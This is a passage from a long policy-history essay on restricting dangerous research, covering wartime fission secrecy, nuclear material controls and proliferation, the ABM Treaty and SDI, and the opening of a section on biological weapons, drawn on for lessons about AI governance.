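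On 22 April 1939 the French team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The article persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two chemists wrote to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries, and the article may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union.

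This is fairly good evidence that publishing a result can start a rival's programme. It's harder to say how long silence would have delayed it. Only the French and Columbia groups were doing that experiment in early 1939, which suggests that rediscovery might have taken months. But the discovery of fission was public, newspapers were already writing about atomic power, and German physicists had good reason to look for the neutrons.

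### The American publication review

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. In the neutral United States, scientists continued to publish with almost no restrictions. Szilard had calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work, but he withheld his paper on it in February 1940. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis, and suggested paying young physicists extra because someone without a reputation gives up a lot by not publishing. The government's uranium committee did nothing, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

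In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissile element, later called plutonium. Turner agreed to delay publishing it. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that process without seeing its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

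Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had recently joined a publications committee of the National Research Council. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his subcommittee. Its members read the papers by post, released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few people. Authors would get credit later, with the original date. Weart finds that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research, without government participation.

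The main difference from 1939 was the war. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. It also helped that a few editors handled nearly all the papers and that leading physicists backed the plan. The plan's promise of later credit was more or less kept. According to APS News (2024), advice from the government's side to the editor of the *Physical Review* in April 1946 endorsed disclosure in general but did not clear any specific information. He went ahead and printed many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium.

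### Did secrecy cost Germany a reactor?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates in 1940 were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually asked him to keep it secret, and Fermi did.

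German physicists measured a much higher value in January 1941, so they gave up on graphite and chose heavy water, but they never had enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is probably the strongest claim anyone has made for the 1940 censorship.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute it after recalculating the wartime measurements and translating the German reports. Physicists express graphite's absorption of neutrons in millibarns, and a lower number is better for a reactor. Anderson and Fermi got 3.0. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg got 7.5, give or take 1, and another German physicist had calculated that a reactor would fail above 7.8. The modern figure is about 3.2, but Park and colleagues think Fermi's result came from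 a flaw in the experiment.

The German sample contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported this in April 1941, and the German army knew it when it reviewed the project in February 1942. The army's reviewers rejected graphite because they considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany's best graphite manufacturer had relied on petroleum coke from America, and those imports ended in January 1940. Coke of any kind was so scarce that steelmakers ran short.

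The Americans had trouble with graphite too. Szilard and Fermi seriously considered other moderators until physicists visited a small company in Pennsylvania that had found unusually pure petroleum coke at a nearby refinery. The War Production Board then took over the capacity of the largest graphite manufacturer, and Fermi achieved a chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

If Park and colleagues are right, German physicists would have learned from a published American result that graphite was worth purifying, which Hanle was already telling them, but they would still have lacked the coke they needed. The case isn't conclusive, since a manager at the German firm claimed in 1947 that it could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, and a published result might have led someone to ask for it. Still, a lack of suitable material seems to explain the German choice better than American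 secrecy does.

### What the Soviet Union learned from silence, spies and an official report

Secrecy can also reveal the work it is meant to hide. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an officer, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. Flyorov had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940. A Soviet physicist later claimed that the lack of any American response to that discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed, according to a history by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books.

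Flyorov's inference was correct, but it didn't bring about a crash programme, and the Soviet government had other sources of information. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already urged military use of atomic energy, citing mostly foreign research. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British and American work. Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by both his scientists and his spies. According to the Wilson Center, its scientific director was still pleading for more support in September 1944.

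Spies mattered more to the Soviet bomb program than the missing papers did. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, they passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Receiving it from two sources reassured Soviet officials that it wasn't disinformation, and the Soviet Union copied the design for its first test.

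The American government also published a great deal. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to set clear limits on what people could discuss before journalists and tens of thousands of former employees decided for themselves. The report left out the most advanced technical secrets, but Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. Groves had underestimated how much time a competitor saves by knowing which general approaches worked.

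In 1949 American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes part of that speed to spying but concludes that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb within a few years without it.

Espionage also weakened the earliest attempt to control the material. Britain and the United States had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore, leaving the Soviet Union with ore poorly suited to making enough enriched uranium for a bomb. But that ore was good enough for making plutonium, and Soviet scientists learned from the stolen design how to use plutonium in a bomb. Information and material can therefore substitute for each other to some extent, so a leak of one makes control of the other less effective.

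### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government, whereas ordinary classification begins when an official stamps a document. Congress later opened up much of the information about civilian power, but the principle is still law.

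Secrecy about the physics had its main courtroom test in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article about how the hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He had relied on unclassified publications, interviews and tours of weapons factories, and he wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of a debate about weapons policy. The government sued, arguing that publication would help other countries build hydrogen bombs. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish. He reasoned that a wrongful delay could be put right later, unlike a thermonuclear war.

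The order lasted about six months. During the dispute, a researcher found that the Los Alamos library had been lending out weapons reports that officials had declassified by mistake. A computer programmer, Chuck Hansen, wrote a letter containing much of the same information, and a Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

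By suing, the government had confirmed that the article was broadly right, which Morland could not have proved alone, and had made many more people curious about it. But no new country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article, and even a state with fission weapons would still need years of difficult work to build one. The case suggests that a legal ban on ideas works badly against outsiders who piece them together from public sources. It is weaker evidence about keeping detailed engineering secret, because the government never lost most of those secrets in court.

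### The Nth Country Experiment

The American government had already tested how well secrecy kept others from designing a bomb. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory hired physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the project, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn.

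The participants had to design an explosive powerful enough to matter militarily. They could use anything in the open literature but no classified information, and they could assume that their imaginary country was able to get fissile material. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and laboratory staff sent back the results it would probably have produced.

They finished in about two and a half years, with roughly three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged the design credible. Two inexperienced people at a time had worked out on paper information the law had protected since 1946, without industrial effort or stolen documents.

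The result is limited mainly because nobody built anything. The participants also had an American scientific education, and the laboratory's staff saved them from having to run real experiments. They worked 20 years after Hiroshima, when everyone knew that a bomb was possible and the Smyth Report had described the general approach.

Livermore's history shows how much tacit knowledge can matter. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), the designers at the laboratory, which the government founded in 1952, had all the explicit knowledge that Los Alamos could give them, but their first two tests failed. One explosion didn't knock over the tower that held the device. The designers had made the task harder by trying unusual materials and designs, so the failures don't show that a cautious copy would have failed too.

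Other programmes fit the same pattern. Even with stolen plans, Soviet scientists needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took, partly because they had to build a whole nuclear industry. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but the 1946 Act cut off further help, and British engineers developed a somewhat different bomb. If news reports are right, in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme. Libya bought nuclear equipment from Pakistani suppliers but, as far as Dennis can tell, had nobody who could use it.

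Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme but doesn't stop it. A very good astrophysicist needs about ten years at an American laboratory to become a weapons designer, and the United States had only about 50 such people even at the height of the Cold War. But a country can hire foreigners, as Iran apparently did with a former Soviet weapons scientist. Skill also gets easier to acquire as manufacturers build it into equipment. In the 1930s a laboratory that wanted a particle accelerator usually needed one of the inventor's students, but today it can buy the machine.

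### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The cost of the first bombs shows why governments turned to controlling material. The Manhattan Project had spent about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945.

| Site or purpose | Cost, millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
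| Los Alamos, New Mexico (design and assembly of the bombs) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development elsewhere | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the fissile material, accounted for 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending. Adding operating materials and heavy water brings the share to about 90%, although a small part of Oak Ridge's budget paid for research. Los Alamos, which designed the bomb and held the most famous secrets, accounted for 4%. Obstructing the production of fissile material would therefore have raised the cost of a bomb for other countries far more than obstructing its design.

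These figures overstate what the same material would cost a later country. The Americans built three kinds of enrichment plant at Oak Ridge because they didn't know which would work, and they paid extra to build them quickly during the war. Knowing which method to choose would have saved a later country a lot of money, and that knowledge came from research.

### Safeguards and export controls

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs the main system for checking that governments don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's safeguards. Under these safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and reports what enters, leaves or changes form. Inspectors weigh and sample the material and compare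 what they find with the records. They also seal containers and install cameras. If too much material is missing, the agency asks the government to explain.

Export controls apply earlier, to the equipment for making the material. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then agreed on a list of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set guidelines for sensitive exports. A country that wants a secret enrichment plant has to make the controlled parts itself or smuggle them, which costs money and gives intelligence agencies a chance to detect the effort.

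Both measures have gaps. Inspectors under a basic agreement mostly visit sites that a government has declared, and in 1991 they learned that Iraq had run a large undeclared programme. The agency responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it binds only governments that accept it, and about 140 have. The treaty also lets members enrich uranium and extract plutonium for peaceful purposes, so a government can get very close to a bomb without breaking the rules.

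From 1953 the American Atoms for Peace programme spread reactors and training to many countries in exchange for promises of peaceful use. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reports that the programme probably accelerated proliferation but also produced important parts of the control system. He considers physical assets much easier to govern than knowledge. People who want to control AI through chips usually take fissile material as their model.

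### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret Defense Department study had named eight countries that might acquire them within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. By the end of 1973 only China and Israel had done so. India and South Africa followed, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs in 1989.

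Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Vermeer counts ten that have ever made or acquired them, and dozens that could have. The fears in the 1960s about how far nuclear weapons would spread were exaggerated, but that doesn't show that safeguards and export controls were the reason they didn't spread further.

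Carl Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk* (2023), argues that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. Controls on material made it harder to acquire, and other factors reduced the benefits. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed those of its Warsaw Pact allies. A norm against acquiring the bomb, related to the taboo against using it, made it less prestigious and less useful. Nuclear-weapon-free zones, starting with Latin America's in 1967, let neighbours reassure one another. Demand for the bomb was also low in many countries.

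Countries that have the material but no bomb are the best evidence for these rival explanations. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored abroad, and Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium commercially. A shortage of material doesn't explain why these countries have no bomb. Sweden seriously considered building one but gave up the idea in the 1960s, before the export controls existed.

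Pakistan and North Korea pose a different problem for the claim that controlling material prevented proliferation. They wanted the bomb enough to accept poverty and isolation, and they eventually got it. Material control can only have been decisive for countries that wanted the bomb but were less determined or less capable, probably including Libya and Iraq. It was probably also decisive for terrorist groups, which have no alliances to lose and don't care about treaties. None is known to have obtained enough fissile material for a bomb.

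South Korea shows why the explanations are hard to separate. In the 1970s it had a secret weapons programme and was negotiating to buy a plant from France that could extract plutonium. The United States pressed both governments, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. American officials had leverage because South Korea depended on their military protection. They also needed something to object to, and the plant was a large, visible purchase from which they could infer the government's plans. If South Korea had needed only a few physicists and published research to build a weapon, American pressure might have been far less effective.

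So the small number of nuclear states does not show how well material control works. A reasonable guess is that most countries that never tried to build a weapon did not want one, and that the difficulty of obtaining fissile material gave other governments enough time and warning to dissuade or obstruct several that did try.

### Research that makes the material cheaper

The chokepoint depends on enrichment being difficult, and research has made enrichment easier. The largest enrichment plant at Oak Ridge pushed uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times, in a building about half a mile long. A gas centrifuge separates uranium by spinning the gas very fast, and a centrifuge plant uses around one-fiftieth of the electricity for the same output. The plant can be fairly small and gives off little heat, so it is hard to find by satellite. In the falling-cost model, this was a sudden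 drop rather than a smooth yearly fall.

Much of the improvement came from Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviet Union had captured and put to work on centrifuges after the war. The Soviets released him in 1956, and he repeated some of the work at the University of Virginia, where it wasn't classified. In 1960 the American government persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, but by then Zippe had explained the approach in unclassified reports.

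The most damaging leak came later, from development work. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. There he had access to centrifuge designs and supplier lists. He returned to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan was producing weapons-grade uranium within about a decade and tested bombs in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

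Export controls had a mixed record against Khan. He bought many components openly in Europe because the control lists covered complete centrifuges better than their parts, and governments tightened the lists afterwards. The suppliers' names may have been as useful to him as the drawings. Even so, Pakistan needed years of trial and error to get its centrifuges working reliably, and Libya never did.

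Laser enrichment, which Bostrom suggested scientists should leave alone, could make a plant even smaller. In 2001 the American government classified a laser process developed by Silex, a private Australian company, in one of the few cases where the born-secret rule has covered a privately financed invention. The government didn't forbid the technology, and in 2012 regulators licensed a commercial laser plant in North Carolina, which its owners never built. The American Physical Society had asked the regulators to assess the risk of proliferation before granting such licences, but they declined to require these assessments.

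Classification has probably slowed the spread of engineering details, but it hasn't stopped others from trying laser enrichment. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA. Nobody is known to have made a bomb's worth of material that way. If the remaining obstacles are engineering problems, further commercial development could remove them. Material controls that worked against large plants would then cover much less.

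### Iran after the attacks of June 2025

Iran's programme began with designs from Khan's network. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and from 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60%, far above the level power stations use and close to weapons grade.

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The attacks did very heavy damage, but estimates of how long they delayed Iran's nuclear work varied. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon afterwards said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be running some centrifuges again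 within months.

Iran's enriched uranium may have survived the attacks. The IAEA estimated that on the day they began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard if Iran enriched it further. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the lower levels, so a small plant could do the rest. The containers are small enough to move by lorry, and inspectors could not confirm where they were.

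Iran's expertise is harder to assess. Iran had been building and running centrifuges for about two decades, and thousands of people had worked in the programme. The killings were an attempt to destroy tacit knowledge, which bombing a building can't do. They might do the most damage to weapon design, where a country may have only a handful of experienced people. But Iran had kept enriching uranium despite assassinations of its nuclear scientists since 2010, presumably because the survivors had trained others.

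Earlier attacks had different results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, partly by a method the Americans had used at Oak Ridge in the 1940s. According to Dennis, intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's skill because they expected it to start where other states had left off. Syria didn't rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. It had relied on North Korean help and had few experts of its own, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding difficult anyway. Iran in 2025 had far more expertise than either country.

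The attacks also made Iran's nuclear program harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and inspectors left the country. Some returned in August, but not to the bombed enrichment plants. The United Nations restored its sanctions at the end of September. In November the agency reported that it still could not verify the stock of enriched uranium, which its inspectors had measured regularly until June.

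## Missile defence: a treaty that allowed research and banned development

The 1972 treaty on missile defence, unlike nuclear safeguards, had no inspectors, so the United States and the Soviet Union had to choose restrictions that each could check from outside the other's territory. They allowed research and banned most development, then spent much of the next thirty years arguing about where research ended and development began.

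Each country deterred a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, and if its rival built a shield, it would build more missiles to get through. There was also a fear that in a crisis a country with a partial shield might strike first, hoping to destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and stop the few that were left.

### Where development began

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States shut down its own in North Dakota in 1976. Each country promised in Article V "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. Both could still develop and test fixed, land-based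 systems at agreed ranges.

The treaty doesn't mention research or define development. In July 1972 the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told a Senate committee that the ban on development applied from the point where "field testing is initiated on either a prototype or breadboard model". A breadboard model is a rough working assembly that engineers build to try out a design. Smith said the Soviet delegation understood "development" in the same way. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study by Congress's advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, reproduces his answer.

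He also gave a reason. Each country checked on the other with what the treaty calls national technical means, chiefly satellites and radars, and these couldn't see inside a laboratory. The negotiators therefore allowed more than research. A team could turn a known principle into a working laser, which is already development in the ordinary sense, and break no rule until it took the laser outdoors. (The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries signed the same year, also bans development without mentioning research.)

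Compliance with the treaty was easiest to check for large objects. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Although the radar was detected quickly, the Soviet government took six years to agree to dismantle it, in September 1989, and admitted the violation a month later.

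### The Strategic Defense Initiative and the word "component"

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) funded work on lasers, electromagnetic guns and homing projectiles, many of which would need to operate in space. The administration described the programme as research that would let a president decide in the 1990s whether to develop a defence.

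The Pentagon planned 15 major experiments, some well outside any laboratory, and argued that all of them complied with the treaty. Five would test fixed, land-based components, which the treaty allowed at agreed ranges. The Pentagon said the rest would use only devices too limited to count as "components". In one of these, an aircraft would carry optical sensors to observe missile tests. Flying a component would have violated Article V, but the Pentagon called the equipment an "adjunct". In another, engineers would build an early-warning satellite that couldn't process launch data in real time. The Pentagon would test some weapons against satellites instead of missiles, although a warhead coasting above the atmosphere moves much like a satellite.

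A group campaigning for the treaty replied that Nike-Zeus, an early American system, had used four types of radar. By the Pentagon's reasoning, the group argued, each radar was an adjunct to the other three, so Nike-Zeus had no radar components at all. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that SDI complied with the treaty under the Pentagon's definitions but might not under others.

Soviet satellites and radars could detect a test in orbit, but not whether the designers had left out a few circuits that somebody could add later. Although drawing the line at field testing made the activity visible, the two governments could still disagree about what was being tested.

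### The "broad interpretation" of October 1985

On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed new kinds of missile defence to be tested and developed. *SDI and the ABM Treaty* (Irish, 1986) reports that a group of officials had privately adopted this reading two days earlier.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the detailed case that the United States could develop and test in space missile defences that used new technologies such as lasers, and needed Soviet agreement only to deploy them. The treaty defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer took that list to limit the definition, which left out lasers. In his view, lasers were covered only by Agreed Statement D, a side agreement in which the two countries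 promised to discuss specific limits if anyone created systems based on "other physical principles".

Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, rejects this because of the treaty's wording. The drafters had no reason to write "currently" unless they expected other components later, and Agreed Statement D calls the future inventions ABM systems. John Rhinelander, who had been legal adviser to the American delegation, argued that it would have been absurd for Soviet negotiators to restrict their own country's strength permanently and leave the American one free. In 1972 the Soviet Union was good at producing existing kinds of interceptor in large numbers, while the United States was more likely to invent new ones. Irish thinks the drafting was unclear but still favours the narrow reading, because a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race could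 hardly cover only the technology of 1972. The narrow reading seems clearly better.

After protests from Congress and the NATO allies, Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise on 14 October. The administration considered the broad reading correct but would keep to the narrow one. No SDI project was due to go beyond research until the early 1990s. Irish suspects that the Pentagon raised the issue early to stop Reagan from reaffirming the narrow reading at his first summit with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that November.

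Harbour reports that Congress then refused to fund tests that the narrow reading ruled out. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally gave up the broad reading. The restriction survived largely because American legislators controlled the money, and satellites played no part. The Soviet Union had no comparable check on its military.

### The Soviet proposal to ban research

The Soviet government, by contrast, wanted to restrict research too. When arms talks opened in Geneva in March 1985, it proposed to ban the development of space weapons "including scientific research".

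The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had set out his country's case in January. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), he told Shultz that a country with a working shield could launch a nuclear first strike with impunity. He asked why anyone should build a shield when it was simpler to get rid of the sword. Shultz had already said that research could not be "effectively or verifiably banned".

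Gromyko soon conceded much of Shultz's point. According to the CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986), he acknowledged in an interview after the meeting that a research ban would be hard to verify, particularly if it covered writing papers inside a laboratory. He added that test areas usually lie next to laboratories, and that a ban might begin with the tests outsiders could see. That would have drawn the line between permitted and banned work roughly where Smith had drawn it in 1972.

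In Geneva the Soviet negotiators tried to define the forbidden research by its purpose. They would allow basic research and exploratory studies but ban "purposeful" research, meaning work under military contracts to create a particular weapon. Like the OECD's statistical categories, this definition depends on a purpose that nobody can observe. An inspector could at least ask to see a contract, but a government can hide or reword it.

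Gorbachev told *Time* magazine in August 1985 that he wanted to act so early because interest in the later stages would "evaporate" if the work stopped in its initial phase. This is the argument that research creates interests that push towards use. He also said that he didn't mean fundamental science, and that satellites able to read a car's licence plate could monitor tests outside a laboratory.

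By the summer of 1986 the Soviet negotiators had dropped the words "scientific research" from their proposed ban. They now proposed to ban building mock-ups and test models of space-based defences, indoors or outdoors, and to open laboratories so that each country could check compliance. The CIA considered this a change of tactics, because the proposal restricted the same activities as before and a ban on science had found little support in the West.

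The offer to open laboratories weakens the claim that development was the earliest stage anyone could verify, because what outsiders can observe depends partly on the access governments give them. In 1985 the United States had itself suggested mutual visits to laboratories, though only to clear up misunderstandings about each other's research. With regular inspections, the two countries might have been able to enforce a stricter line than Smith's, at least for objects as conspicuous as a model of a weapon, but they would still have been unable to inspect calculations.

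A shared definition would also have stopped American projects at an earlier stage than Soviet ones. Soviet engineers built mock-ups after the state had approved a weapon for full-scale development, while American engineers often built them before anyone had chosen a design.

### Reykjavik, 1986

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve each country's strategic weapons. In return, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wanted both countries to keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine any space-based parts of a missile defence to laboratories. By the last session they were discussing abolishing all nuclear weapons within the decade.

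Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on the word "laboratory". In the Soviet record, published by the National Security Archive as *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had deliberately left the word out of their draft, and Reagan said yes. Reagan argued that researchers sometimes have to go outside, and that accepting the word would look to Americans like surrendering SDI. Gorbachev replied that he would sign within two minutes if the Americans kept the work indoors. Reagan couldn't believe that Gorbachev would give up a historic agreement over one word, and Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle.

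How much the word mattered depended on how one read the treaty. The narrow reading already banned field tests of space-based components, so the word would mainly have ended the experiments with "adjuncts". On the broad reading, it would have removed most of the freedom the administration had claimed a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reported Shultz as saying that confinement would keep SDI from proceeding "at all forcefully". The newspaper inferred that Gorbachev, by asking for changes, had conceded that the existing treaty wouldn't stop the programme. He may equally have wanted to close a loophole the Americans had only just claimed.

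Soviet officials later looked for a measurable boundary. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov suggests a numerical limit below which research would be unrestricted. Soviet negotiators also proposed a list of devices that either country could put into space, with inspections before launch. Either scheme would have been easier to apply than the word "component", but the two governments never agreed on either.

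Allowing research therefore made arms control harder. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that a vigorous research programme could lead the Soviet Union to conclude that the United States meant to deploy a defence. At Reykjavik, the dispute over SDI research, which was years from producing a weapon, blocked an agreement to destroy thousands of existing weapons. Some of that loss was temporary, since the two countries signed treaties in 1987 and 1991 to reduce their nuclear forces without settling the argument over SDI.

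### American withdrawal

In 2001 the treaty began to obstruct tests that the United States wanted to run. According to NTI's *ABM Treaty*, a history by an American non-profit organisation, a Pentagon review that July found that three upcoming activities might violate the treaty: building a test site in Alaska, tracking long-range missiles with ships' radars, and using ABM radars together with other radars in an interceptor test. The administration said that the treaty did not prevent research or laboratory work.

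President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day the Pentagon announced that it would build interceptor silos in Alaska by 2004, and Russia abandoned START II, an agreement to cut offensive weapons. The treaty's limits on field testing were strict enough that the United States withdrew so that it could run the tests, and nothing in the treaty could prevent it from leaving.

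### What the research led to

In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment predicted that growing research budgets would create a constituency for more research, then for demonstrations and then for deployment. SDI is a demanding test of that prediction because it had a president's support and a lot of money.

In 1985 the administration planned to raise annual spending on missile defence from about $1 billion in 1984 to more than eight times that level by 1990. Actual spending in 1990 was less than half the planned amount. The SDI budget rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to about $3.6 billion in 1988, then stayed between roughly $3 billion and $4 billion a year. By 1993 the United States had spent around $30 billion on SDI and had deployed no weapons in space. President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal in 1991 to stopping a limited attack, and in 1993 the Clinton administration ended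 SDI and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles.

One explanation is that the system wasn't feasible. A single warhead can destroy a city, so a shield against thousands of them has to be nearly perfect, and the attacker can add decoys. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society judged that scientists would need a decade or more of research just to find out whether lasers and particle beams could provide such a defence.

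The administration wanted a defence that would be cheaper to deploy than the missiles needed to overcome it, and nobody showed how to build one. Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, estimated that maintaining an effective defence of the population could cost $100 billion to $200 billion a year if the Soviet Union kept adapting to it.

The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for the programme and probably explains much of what happened in 1991 and 1993, but it can't explain the earlier retreat. By September 1985, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, protecting the whole population against a determined Soviet attack no longer appeared to be a goal of SDI. The budget also levelled off three years before the Soviet Union broke up.

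The treaty may have contributed too, by keeping the most ambitious tests out of space. But the United States could run those tests from June 2002 and still put no interceptors in orbit over the next two decades, which suggests the main obstacles were technical and financial.

The research did lead to a smaller system. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California, meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. They destroy a warhead by colliding with it. The US Army first did this in a 1984 test that it had planned before SDI existed. So the prediction that research would lead to deployment was wrong about Reagan's shield but partly right about missile defence in general. The organisations and contractors survived each change of goal, and the United States deployed interceptors once a president wanted a more modest system and left the treaty.

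In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a national missile defence that, like SDI, includes interceptors in space. Launching them is now far cheaper than it was in the 1980s. If the United States deploys them, SDI will look more like research that was too expensive to apply for forty years than research that led nowhere.

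## Biological weapons and pathogen research: when materials are cheap and skill is scarce

Governments can control nuclear weapons partly because fissile material is scarce and hard to make. Biological weapons need no comparably scarce ingredient, since most dangerous pathogens exist in nature and a small sample multiplies. Apart from a lack of interest, a shortage of skill seems to have kept most states and terrorists from using disease as a weapon. Most governments have promised not to develop biological weapons. The United States now also refuses to pay for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and in November 2026 it issued rules on where its scientists may buy made-to-order DNA. The DNA rules probably reduce risk more for the burden they impose than the funding ban does, though they cover only part of the market so far.

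### A ban on development with no inspectors

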